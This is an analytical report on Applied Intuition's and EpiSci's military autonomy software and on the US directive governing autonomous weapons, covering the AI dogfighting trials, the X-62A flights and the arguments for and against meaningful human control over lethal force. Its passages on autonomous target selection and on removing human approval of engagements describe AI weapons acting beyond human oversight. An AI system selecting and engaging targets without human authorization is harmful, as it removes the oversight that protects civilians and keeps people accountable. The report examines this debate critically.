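# Applied Intuition's defense autonomy work and the debate over autonomous weapons

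## US rules on autonomous weapons, and how Applied Intuition entered defense, 2012 to 2023

Qasar Younis and Peter Ludwig founded Applied Intuition, a Silicon Valley software company, in 2017. It began with simulation tools for self-driving cars and now also sells software that runs military aircraft, vehicles and ships. In February 2025 it bought EpiSci, a company whose AI had flown a modified F-16 fighter. Its defense work is part of a long debate among governments, officers and arms-control groups about how far a machine may go in choosing what to attack, and what a person must still decide. The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, a policy the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

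### From carmakers to the Army

The company's early product let customers design and test an autonomous system in a virtual environment before trying it on a road, according to Contrary Research's *Applied Intuition*. The developer builds a synthetic scene, computes what the vehicle's sensors would register there, feeds that to the driving software and watches the result. Because a simulated crash damages nothing, the developer can repeat the test in snow or at night. Ludwig said in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in 2024, *Statement of Mr. Peter Ludwig*, that eighteen of the top twenty carmakers outside China were customers.

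Applied Intuition started small in defense, winning three contracts in 2022 and 2023 through Small Business Innovation Research, a federal program for early work at small firms. Under one of them, it supplied the Air Force with synthetic data for developing autonomous aircraft. Ludwig expected this to help the Pentagon "rapidly assess the safety and lethality of various capabilities". SpaceWar's *AFWERX Prime selects Applied Intuition to accelerate aerial sensor optimization* (2023) reports a May 2023 award from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm.

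Applied Intuition took a bigger step in November 2022, when it announced a contract worth up to $49 million over 24 months for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, a planned family of uncrewed ground vehicles (Applied Intuition, 2022). The company was to supply a simulation platform on which the program office could evaluate driving software from the Army and other firms. According to Defense Daily's *Army, DIU Tap Eight Firms To Work On Autonomy Software*, the project's navigation vendors were Forterra, Kodiak Robotics, Neya Systems and Overland AI. The vehicles' missions were reconnaissance and surveillance, according to *DIU, Army Select 2 Vendors for Ground Vehicle Autonomy Project* (Cooper, 2022).

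Some of the differences between military and commercial driving relate to combat. In *Can the Army's robotics programs build AI the Silicon Valley way?* (Breaking Defense, 2022), Colin Carroll, then in the company's government relations office, said that it can make sense for a tank to run over a tree that a car must avoid, and that commercial customers always know where a machine will end up when they send it out. An army might not, if it orders a vehicle to patrol an area. The article adds that an armed robot has to position itself for a clear field of fire, and its lead photograph shows a surrogate for the vehicle in a live-fire exercise in 2021. So the program's planners had armed machines in mind, although the company's contract covered testing. Neither the 2022 announcement nor Ludwig's testimony, which is about procurement, addresses who would authorize a vehicle to shoot.

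### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention ...". This includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage but which need no permission to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

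In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and guide the missile, provided the operator decides which targets to engage. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also qualify if crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will detect only the intended targets. The definition of a "specific target group" covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, so a weapon sent to destroy a particular column is semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of a given model in the valley is autonomous. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers that definition the most significant clarification in the new text (Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, reviews the revision line by line).

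Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on how much AI it uses. Gregory Allen illustrates this in a 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, with the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that is fully autonomous without needing machine learning. It loiters for up to nine hours, compares radar emissions with a stored library and attacks the source of a match. Conversely, a vehicle that drives itself with the most modern software is not an autonomous weapon if a gunner picks every target. The navigation software that Applied Intuition's tools evaluated likewise does not make a vehicle an autonomous weapon. The directive binds the Pentagon's components, not their suppliers, so its rules reach contractors through the requirements the military must set for a system.

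The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate", but it sets some specific requirements. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intent, and otherwise break off or get operator input. Controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

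The testing requirements also apply to both kinds of weapon, however the Pentagon buys them. They include realistic trials against an adversary who adapts, a search for unanticipated emergent behavior, and proof that the algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. Later changes to the system require further tests. Testers are to use modeling and simulation "whenever feasible". Applied Intuition was essentially selling both in 2022, though its announcement does not mention the directive.

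Autonomous weapons must also pass the senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target and has passed a preliminary legal review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three officials need more than plans. They require evidence from tests, trained operators, a way to monitor the weapon in service and a completed legal review.

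Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, and that engage equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some forms of jamming do.

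The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or unguided munitions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) keeps the core definitions and the human-judgment standard. Some changes are substantive, but most clarify procedure. A working group now advises on whether a weapon needs review, and the acquisition system must record the answer.

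| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other operating conditions |
| Effect of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles, and networked weapons sited away from the base |
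| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No express rule on renewed approval | New review if algorithms, missions, settings or targets differ substantially |
| Waiver | Three officials request it; legal review still applies | Any one of four officials can request it; no exception for legal review |

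The removal of the rule on lost communications probably has less practical effect than it appears to, though it looks like the most serious loosening because uncrewed aircraft should be expected to face jamming in a war. A weapon built to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode unless another exemption applies. The old rule was still more direct, because it specified what must not happen when the link failed. The change to the waiver clause also probably matters less than it appears to. The clause no longer protects the legal review from being waived, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military departments to conduct one.

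The wider defensive exemption is a more substantial change. Scharre points out that the 2012 text exempted a weapon only if people were close enough to shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text drops that condition.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

Many people, including senior officers, have believed that the directive forbids autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each engagement (a "human in the loop"). In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said Pentagon policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement. Two months later a four-star general made much the same claim about lethal force. CSIS's commentary lists both claims as errors. The colonel's is more striking because the directive expressly exempts defense against drones from senior review.

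Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and deliberately omits the words "human in the loop." Human judgment can come earlier, when a commander authorizes force and an operator activates the weapon. His example of an established system is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but when more missiles arrive than anyone can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and it picks its own targets.

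Horowitz applies this reasoning to three hypothetical weapons. The first is a missile with AI targeting that flies into an area without communications, searches for an aircraft and destroys it. Nobody can call it back, but Horowitz argues that a person exercises the necessary judgment when launching it, as with today's radar-guided missiles. A harder case is a future uncrewed combat aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers, which finds them and launches missiles by itself. He holds the commander who authorized the mission responsible for every shot. Horowitz is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would meet so many kinds of targets and situations that it would probably need close oversight and a narrower mission.

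Horowitz is defending his own office's work, but the directive's text supports his first two corrections. The third, that nothing in the directive regulates research, prototyping or experiments, needs qualifying because design, development and testing all fall within the directive's stated scope. The senior review, however, is not required until formal development, so companies can build and fly an experimental system long before three senior officials have to approve it. A prototype that the military puts into operational use counts as fielded.

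### Meaningful human control

Many arms-control groups and states want a stricter standard, which they call "meaningful human control." The phrase comes from Article 36, a small British organization whose *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to UK policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, while a Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data. Article 36 saw that promising human control excluded very little, since somebody always sets some parameters for a mission. It therefore called for control to be *meaningful* and to apply to *individual attacks*, with three minimum requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each object as a target,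 the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the results.

A later paper, Article 36 (2016), gives the legal argument. The laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the objective, weigh the expected military advantage and call the attack off in certain circumstances. Only people can hold these duties. One attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it must be limited in space and time, or a single judgment at headquarters could cover a whole campaign. On this view, a machine may not move from one attack to the next without fresh human judgment. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control either. In equally complex settings,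 control weakens as a weapon covers a larger area or operates for longer, because civilians may arrive or the commander's aims may change.

Another supporter, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, went further in 2014, asking that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and the means to abort an attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a stone cannot be recalled once it leaves a sling. A definition that rules out weapons armies have long used without controversy cannot identify what is new about autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre's own definition requires an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, a tested weapon, and trained operators.

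People disagree about "meaningful human control" partly because the words "over individual attacks" were dropped from the term. In 2014, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted that the term was circulating without those words, so readers variously took it to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack. According to Horowitz, the US government rejects the term because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet. That objection is strong against the 2014 formula but weaker against Article 36, which asked for "adequate" information and said only that a longer-running system may need some means of timely intervention.

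The directive and Article 36 both hold that a person bears responsibility, but they disagree about how much lethal force one human decision can cover. In the case of the aircraft that hunts bombers, the directive allows one authorization to cover the whole mission if the aircraft has passed review and stays within the time and area its commander intended, and it sets no fixed limit on either. Under Article 36's standard, somebody would have to ask whether the mission is still one attack. The aircraft would need a new human decision if it went on to a second group of bombers in a place where the commander had not considered the risk to civilians.

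### The Human Rights Watch review and the replies

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the revised directive in 2023. Their earlier paper, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), treated the lack of such control as the defining feature of a fully autonomous weapon. The two groups want a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and rules to keep all others under meaningful human control. The directive contains neither ban, and an autonomous weapon that targets people can go ahead with senior approval, or without it under the waiver. The groups also object that nobody has said what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides, and that the policy does not cover the CIA or border and police agencies. They welcome the new geographic limit.

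Much of the review concerns wording. The 2023 text deleted several references to "control", a word that Human Rights Watch prefers because it covers both judgment and the physical ability to act on it. An unnamed Pentagon official told civil-society groups that the deletion was for "technical accuracy", because the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch also feared that the revised definition of an "unintended engagement" covered only force against the wrong target. The official replied that the aim had been to broaden the definition. The new text still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which weakens the criticism. The critics have a better case against the phrase "sufficient confidence", which Scharre, who does not oppose the policy, also reads as a softer requirement than "ensure".

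Defenders of the directive answer the larger charge by pointing to its review process. Horowitz argues that the requirements mostly restate what every weapon must satisfy, including compliance with the laws of war, and that the extra review gives troops reason to trust the weapons they receive. The word "appropriate" is vague, but Article 36 itself conceded in 2016 that "meaningful" was no more precise until states spelled out what it required. The terms remained vague after the directive was revised. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and a 2026 order called for the directive to be updated again.

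Neither side has much of a record to cite. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, and Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had even tried to put one through it. Allen took this as proof that the review is demanding, but it would fit equally well if programs had stayed within the exemptions, or if officers had believed that the policy forbade what they wanted to build. When civil-society groups asked again in January 2023, the official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders may therefore have no public way to find out whether a particular system has passed the review or needed to.

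## EpiSci's AI fighter pilots, 2019 to 2024

EpiSci, which Applied Intuition later bought, wrote software to fly aircraft in combat. Bo Ryu founded the company, according to GovConWire. It was still small in March 2022, when *Capabilities for HAYSTAC* (Ryu, 2022) reported more than 30 employees and $32 million in bookings to date.

Some of that business was in small drones and in machines that coordinate as a group. Ryu reported that EpiSci took first place in a 2021 Navy contest for drones that navigate indoors, for which it moved its software from simulation to real drones in under three months. He also reported first place in Golden Horde, an Air Force program on networked weapons. He described EpiSci's contribution to the program as combat algorithms for "networked collaborative autonomy", but did not explain who would choose the targets.

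### Simulated dogfights

EpiSci developed its fighter software in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran from 2019 to August 2020. Eight teams wrote "agents", programs that each flew a simulated F-16 in one-on-one fights at close range. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and a series of practice opponents. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the simplest opponent flew straight and level, and the best was trained by fighting earlier versions of itself.

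*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by Lockheed Martin's team, gives the rules of the game in detail, including the equations. An agent received data on both aircraft and set its own aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. It had no trigger and did damage automatically whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet ahead, inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the nose. At *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, so an opponent at 500 feet lost health twice as fast as one at 1,750 feet. A fight ended when either aircraft ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, or after five minutes.

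The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, whereas a pilot in a real fight can lose sight of the enemy. APL tried to give the human pilot in the final much the same information through a virtual-reality headset, which made the contest fairer but no more realistic.

Lockheed's agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that earn a reward. An untrained agent almost never hits anything, so the engineers also rewarded partial progress, such as pointing the nose at the opponent. Because two of the agent's three component networks earned no reward for getting behind the opponent, the classic position of advantage, they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

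Heron Systems, a small Maryland firm, won the final, in which its agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. The agent then won five straight fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, mostly through very accurate gun attacks as the aircraft first met. EpiSci was one of four teams eliminated before the last day. DeMay and colleagues do not rank those four.

The result is good evidence that software can outmaneuver and outaim an expert when it knows exactly where everything is. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. Defense News (2024) reported that the agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the competition for the agency and later became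 EpiSci's president, spoke of the AI's success "in this limited environment."

Despite EpiSci's early exit, DARPA (2020) named it that November as one of five contractors for the larger program that followed, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). The contractors would extend the one-on-one fights to two against one and two against two, first in simulation and later in real aircraft.

### The Red 6 trial

Late in 2020, EpiSci also ran its agent aboard a real aircraft, where it controlled a virtual enemy jet. The War Zone's *Pilot In A Real Aircraft Just Fought An AI-Driven Virtual Enemy Jet* describes the flight, from Camarillo Airport in California. Dan Robinson, the head of the augmented-reality company Red 6, flew a small experimental plane while his helmet display showed him a Chinese J-20 stealth fighter against the sky. EpiSci's software flew the J-20 and reacted to what Robinson did.

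Chris Gentile, an EpiSci vice president, explained in The Batch's *Phantom Menace* that the agent ran on the plane's limited hardware and used data from GPS and inertial sensors. This was harder than working from clean simulator data, but the agent apparently still did not have to find its opponent, because Robinson's instruments reported his position.

EpiSci built the agent from deep learning (large neural networks trained on data), reinforcement learning and hand-written rules. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) draws on AlphaDogfight to compare the strengths and weaknesses of these approaches. Rules run quickly and people can explain them, but they produce little or nothing new. A network trained end to end may discover new tactics, but it needs long training and its choices are very hard to explain. Javorsek favored a hybrid, in which learned networks supply the skill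 and a layer of rules makes the system easier to understand.

The published accounts of the Red 6 trial do not show how EpiSci combined the parts of its system, but Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent, which used learning throughout, shows how a layered design can work. Ten times a second, a selector network chose among three specialist networks: one maneuvered for a position behind the opponent, one took aggressive shots, and one shot more cautiously. In a design like this, engineers can remove or forbid an option without retraining all the lower-level networks.

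Gentile said that EpiSci could restrict its agent to behaviors useful for training beginners, while the agent still responded to the human pilot's tactics and mistakes. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost," he said. Any scheme of human control would need such limits, but these applied to a training opponent, and Gentile himself said that autonomous systems controlling real fighters "may be in the future". Ryu reported that by 2022, licensing the virtual pilot for training through Red 6 brought in more than $1 million a year.

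### The X-62A flights

ACE moved to a real fighter, the X-62A, in December 2022. The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA had planned to fly the AI agents on small drones first, but skipped that phase and saved a year or more. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each flew different software on the jet, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents flew against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was on board. The program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

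The X-62A made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when it spent two weeks in mock dogfights with an F-16 flown by a person. It began with defensive maneuvers, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. Two pilots in the X-62A monitored the AI agents, switched between them and could turn the AI off. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they never had to turn it off during the dogfights.

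Unlike the AlphaDogfight agents, these agents had to obey flight rules. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon as saying it trained and tested them to respect safety and "ethical requirements". The safety requirements were to stay within the airframe's limits and to avoid hitting the ground or another aircraft. The ethical ones were combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

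According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the crews were to break off below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Before a live flight, Shield AI expected its agent to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it began with an advantage, and to die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. Test pilots then found that it closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The engineers limited its closing speed based on its distance from the target, and its aim and safety improved.

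Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the agents' win-loss record on national security grounds. Hefron said that asking who won missed much of the tests' purpose. The flights showed that a machine-learning agent can fly a fighter close to another aircraft, under a pilot's supervision, without a collision. Colonel James Valpiani, the head of the Test Pilot School, said there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

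EpiSci's role is easy to overstate. Its software flew the X-62A in December 2022, and official accounts list it among ACE's partners during the 2023 dogfights, without specifying whose agent flew which fight. The kill-rate targets and the corrected gun approach apply to software that Shield AI trained itself. In March 2022, nine months before the first X-62A flight, Ryu claimed that EpiSci led "all multiagent categories" of ACE, but he gave no scores.

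It is also unclear whose AI flew the jet on the program's best-known flight, which Johns Hopkins APL dates to May 2, 2024. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while AI flew it against a crewed F-16. Fortune (2024) describes an hour of maneuvers at more than 550 miles per hour and up to five times the force of gravity. Shield AI says it was one of the companies that took part, but does not claim that its agent alone flew the jet. This evidence is not enough to credit EpiSci with the flight either.

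### Flying the aircraft and deciding to fire

No account of these flights reports a live weapon. The weapons were simulated in December 2022, the opposing aircraft in September 2023 had a person aboard, and Kohler described Kendall's coming flight as a "simulated combat environment". The mock fights did not require anyone to authorize a real shot, and the officials who described the tests did not say who would have done so.

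The "ethical requirements" do not fill that gap. A weapons engagement zone is the region in which a weapon can be used against a target, and a clear avenue of fire presumably means that nothing else is in the way. These rules help determine whether a shot would be safe and effective, but they do not establish that the target is an enemy or that a person has approved the attack.

The tests also left out target selection, which Directive 3000.09 uses to distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. The organizers chose the single opponent in each dogfight. The same flying skill could serve a semi-autonomous weapon if a pilot selected the enemy aircraft, or an autonomous one if the software did. The two-against-two fights in EpiSci's contract come closer to autonomous target selection because an agent has to decide which opponent to chase, though a person might already have selected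 both as a specific group.

Kendall drew a much broader conclusion after his flight, saying he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He had already argued in December 2023 that human approval was too slow: "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose". He said the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while the AI needs a microsecond. The microsecond figure is probably too low, since the AlphaDogfight agents acted every fiftieth of a second, which is still about ten times faster than a person.

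Speed is a strong reason to let software fly the aircraft and time a gunshot, but a weaker reason to remove human approval of the engagement, which a commander or pilot could often give before the aircraft meet. The delay from seeking approval would matter most when new, unidentified aircraft appear during a fight, but the AI's faster reactions would not establish whether they were hostile. Kendall's hour in the cockpit gave him evidence about how the AI maneuvers but did not test the decision he said he would hand over to it.

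### Calibrated trust and blind faith

ACE's managers said from the start that dogfighting was a means of building trust. The pilot was to become a "battle manager", supervising several aircraft while software handled the close fighting. In his 2022 talk, Javorsek discussed how much trust would be justified. He was then commander of an Air Force test unit and had not yet joined EpiSci.

Javorsek seems to use "calibrated trust" to mean trust based on a measured record and "blind faith" to mean trust without one, though his slides define neither term. Developers of self-driving cars keep a person ready to take over and count the miles between takeovers. Javorsek cited an estimate that it would take 275 million miles to prove a self-driving vehicle at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The Air Force had one suitable aircraft and very few flight hours, yet it was trying to go almost directly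 to full autonomy. He wanted it to turn ordinary crewed fighters into test aircraft, introduce automation one pilot aid at a time and count the flight hours between takeovers.

By that standard, the X-62A's clean record is encouraging but short. Even if a human had to take over from an AI on an average of one flight in ten, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of 21 flights without a takeover. The team also kept changing the software, so no single version was tested for long.

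SoarTech, the contractor that studied pilots' trust for ACE, used a more exact definition. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, compares three probabilities: the pilot's chance of succeeding at a task, the software's chance, and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance. A pilot trusts the software too much if he believes it is better than he is when it is actually worse. For example, if he would win 70% of fights and the software would win 50%, but he thinks it would win 90%, he will leave it in control when he should take over. Trusting it too little is the reverse mistake.

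SoarTech proposed detecting such mistakes by tracking a pilot's heart rate, eye movements, takeovers and attention to other tasks. It also designed displays to correct a pilot's trust in the AI, including one that estimated the AI's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots liked a simple indicator of whether the aircraft was on the offensive or defensive, but the win estimate was hard to compute. Taylor notes that calibrating trust well sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the AI less.

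These measures depend on a task with a clear outcome, such as whether the software wins a dogfight or keeps its distance. A high win rate is no evidence that software judges well whether to attack an aircraft at all, which depends on who is in it, what orders are in force and what else the shot might hit. Even if scores supported Ryu's claim that human pilots rated EpiSci's agents the most trustworthy in ACE, the ratings would be weak evidence about control over force.

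Trust in the software's flying can still affect human control indirectly. A pilot who does not have to fly has more attention for deciding whether to shoot, which is the strongest argument for ACE's division of labor. But that pilot also watches the aircraft less closely. If the software is also allowed to fire, justified trust in its flying could leave the pilot with a poor grasp of the situation when a shot needs to be stopped. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) still treats dividing a pilot's attention between the autonomy and other tasks as a key challenge.

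The Air Force has since begun to address the shortage of test aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16, one of a group converted for such tests. A pilot on board can switch the agent off. The announcement does not name the agent's developer or report any weapon release. A newer DARPA program on combat beyond visual range will use the aircraft, and Inside Defense reported that EpiSci and PhysicsAI had won a $6 million contract for that program. At such distances a pilot cannot check the sensors by eye, so identifying the target is a much larger part of the problem than in a dogfight. Valpiani, by then a general managing the program, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far combat AI can be trusted in the confusion of a real war.

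## Applied Intuition's combat software and its statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

Applied Intuition announced its purchase of EpiSci on February 6, 2025. Applied Intuition had worked mostly on land vehicles until then, according to Courtney Albon, a reporter for the defense publication C4ISRNET. EpiSci brought software for uncrewed aircraft, surface warfare, ship tracking and missile-tracking satellites. Jason Brown, general manager of Applied Intuition's defense business, told Albon he hoped to sell autonomy for older military equipment as well as new drones, in a market "about to explode".

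Applied Intuition sells the military both autonomy software and tools for testing it. The company had begun supplying its own autonomy software before the purchase. In his 2024 testimony to Congress, Ludwig listed off-road driving software among its products, alongside the tools for testing other firms' software. It kept selling the tools, and in January 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a contract worth up to $171 million for its development and testing platform.

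A photo caption in *Securing Land, Air, Sea, and Space* (2025), Applied Intuition's account of its purchase of EpiSci, credits EpiSci with the agent that flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the X-62A. Other published accounts don't make clear who developed the agent. The caption is the most direct evidence of EpiSci's part in the flight, but it comes from EpiSci's new owner.

### From a driverless squad vehicle to drones that strike

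Early in 2025, Army leaders visited the company's headquarters and asked it to put its commercial technology on a military vehicle quickly. Applied Intuition's *Making Military Vehicles Intelligent* (2025) describes the result, an Infantry Squad Vehicle (a light open truck for carrying soldiers) that could drive itself after ten days' work. The engineers installed a robot to turn the steering wheel and press the pedals. Operators in a Humvee set the truck's routes, watched its progress and received hazard alerts. The company's team then ran supply and scouting missions with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division for two weeks in Louisiana, updating the software during the missions. The company mentions no weapon on the truck, and following a route does not involve choosing targets.

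The Army gave its next contracts for driverless squad vehicles, totaling $15.5 million, to Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI, according to Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast track self driving squad vehicle* (2025). Overland AI and Forterra had also supplied navigation software for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, so Applied Intuition was now selling the same kind of product as firms whose software its tools were meant to evaluate.

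Applied Intuition's software came closer to weapons in the Army's program for launched effects, small drones that soldiers release from aircraft or vehicles to scout, jam or strike. Ryan (2025), in *Program Executive Office*, reports that soldiers tried out drones from AEVEX, Anduril, Raytheon and others at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State in August 2025. Applied Intuition's software ran AEVEX's drone, the Atlas. According to the company, operators handed control to the software after several aircraft had taken off, and the software coordinated them through a series of missions.

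The company says its software lets drones "detect, identify and strike high-value targets" even when an enemy disrupts communications. It does not say whether any drone carried a live warhead, or whether the soldiers or the software chose the targets. Its phrase "teaming with soldiers" to carry out "desired mission objectives" suggests that people set the objectives, but an objective could be as specific as one particular truck or as broad as any truck in the area. AEVEX later announced that the Army had selected the Atlas for initial fielding, but that selection does not establish that Applied Intuition's software will run the drones in service.

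In July 2026 the company added its software to another drone, the Mayhem 10. Its maker, AeroVironment, is known for the Switchblade, a small drone that circles until it dives onto a target. The Mayhem 10 can carry ten pounds of sensors, jamming equipment or explosives more than 100 kilometers. According to AeroVironment's *AV and Applied Intuition Establish Strategic Collaboration to Advance Uncrewed Teaming* (2026), a team of the drones under one operator would use Applied Intuition's Acuity ISR/Strike software (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) to "autonomously find, fix, track, target, and engage targets".

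AV and Applied Intuition had shown several of the drones swarming and adapting to threats, but they reported no strike. DefenseScoop's *AV and Applied Intuition team up* (2026) adds that an Applied Intuition spokesperson declined to say whether the work fell under an existing Army contract. The companies are offering the combined product, but it is unclear whether the Army has bought it.

Applied Intuition's software could also be used in air defense. SNC and Applied Intuition (2025) announced a partnership to combine SNC's systems for shooting down drones and missiles with Applied Intuition's driving and mission-control software. They did not say that the software would choose targets. If it did, the weapon might still not need senior review, because the directive exempts supervised defensive weapons.

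### Recognition software on five destroyers

The best-documented use of the company's recognition software is at sea. In March 2026 the company delivered a kit that collects sensor data aboard ships to train AI. In DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026), Brown compared the kit with the data systems behind driverless cars, which he called "a solved problem". In April the company also agreed to work with the shipbuilder HII on "Warship OS", an operating system for crewed and uncrewed warships (Applied Intuition, 2026).

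In October the Navy ordered a working system for five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The contract is worth $25 million, a figure Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) attributes to Breaking Defense. Cameras and infrared sensors feed software that detects, tracks and classifies nearby vessels. Sailors on the bridge see the results as overlays on a screen, with alerts when a vessel's course looks dangerous. The combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, also receives each vessel's classification and predicted movement, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026).

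The system also records sensor data and selects useful clips. When conditions allow, it sends them by satellite to engineers ashore, who retrain the models and send new versions back to the ships. The Navy can later use the same computers, sensors and data links for other recognition models. Ludwig said the existing "surface warfare picture" depended on "brittle manual processes", so the company evidently has combat in mind as well as safe navigation. But nothing published about the contract connects the software to a weapon.

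### One recognition program, three uses

Suppose the Navy had a program that could recognize a certain type of fast attack boat. A ship's crew or a drone could use it, and the directive would treat the two uses very differently. The example is partly hypothetical because the company has not said whether the destroyers' system and the Mayhem 10 software, which both carry the Acuity name, share a recognition model.

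| Use of the program | Who selects the target | Category under the directive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing boats to a ship's crew | The crew, if it attacks at all | Not a weapon in itself | Documented in the contract for five destroyers |
| Guiding a drone to a boat an operator chose | The operator | Semi-autonomous weapon | Hypothetical; the AEVEX demonstration may have worked this way |
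| Letting a drone choose which boat to attack | The software | Autonomous weapon | Hypothetical; the companies' description of the Mayhem 10 would allow it |

The directive could still apply if the Navy changed the display's purpose, because it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions on armed platforms with people aboard, such as destroyers. A collision warning is not a weapon function, but if the Navy used the same labels to point out targets for a missile, the program would become part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It would then have to meet the directive's testing rules, but it would not need the senior review as long as the crew selected every target and the weapon had no autonomous mode.

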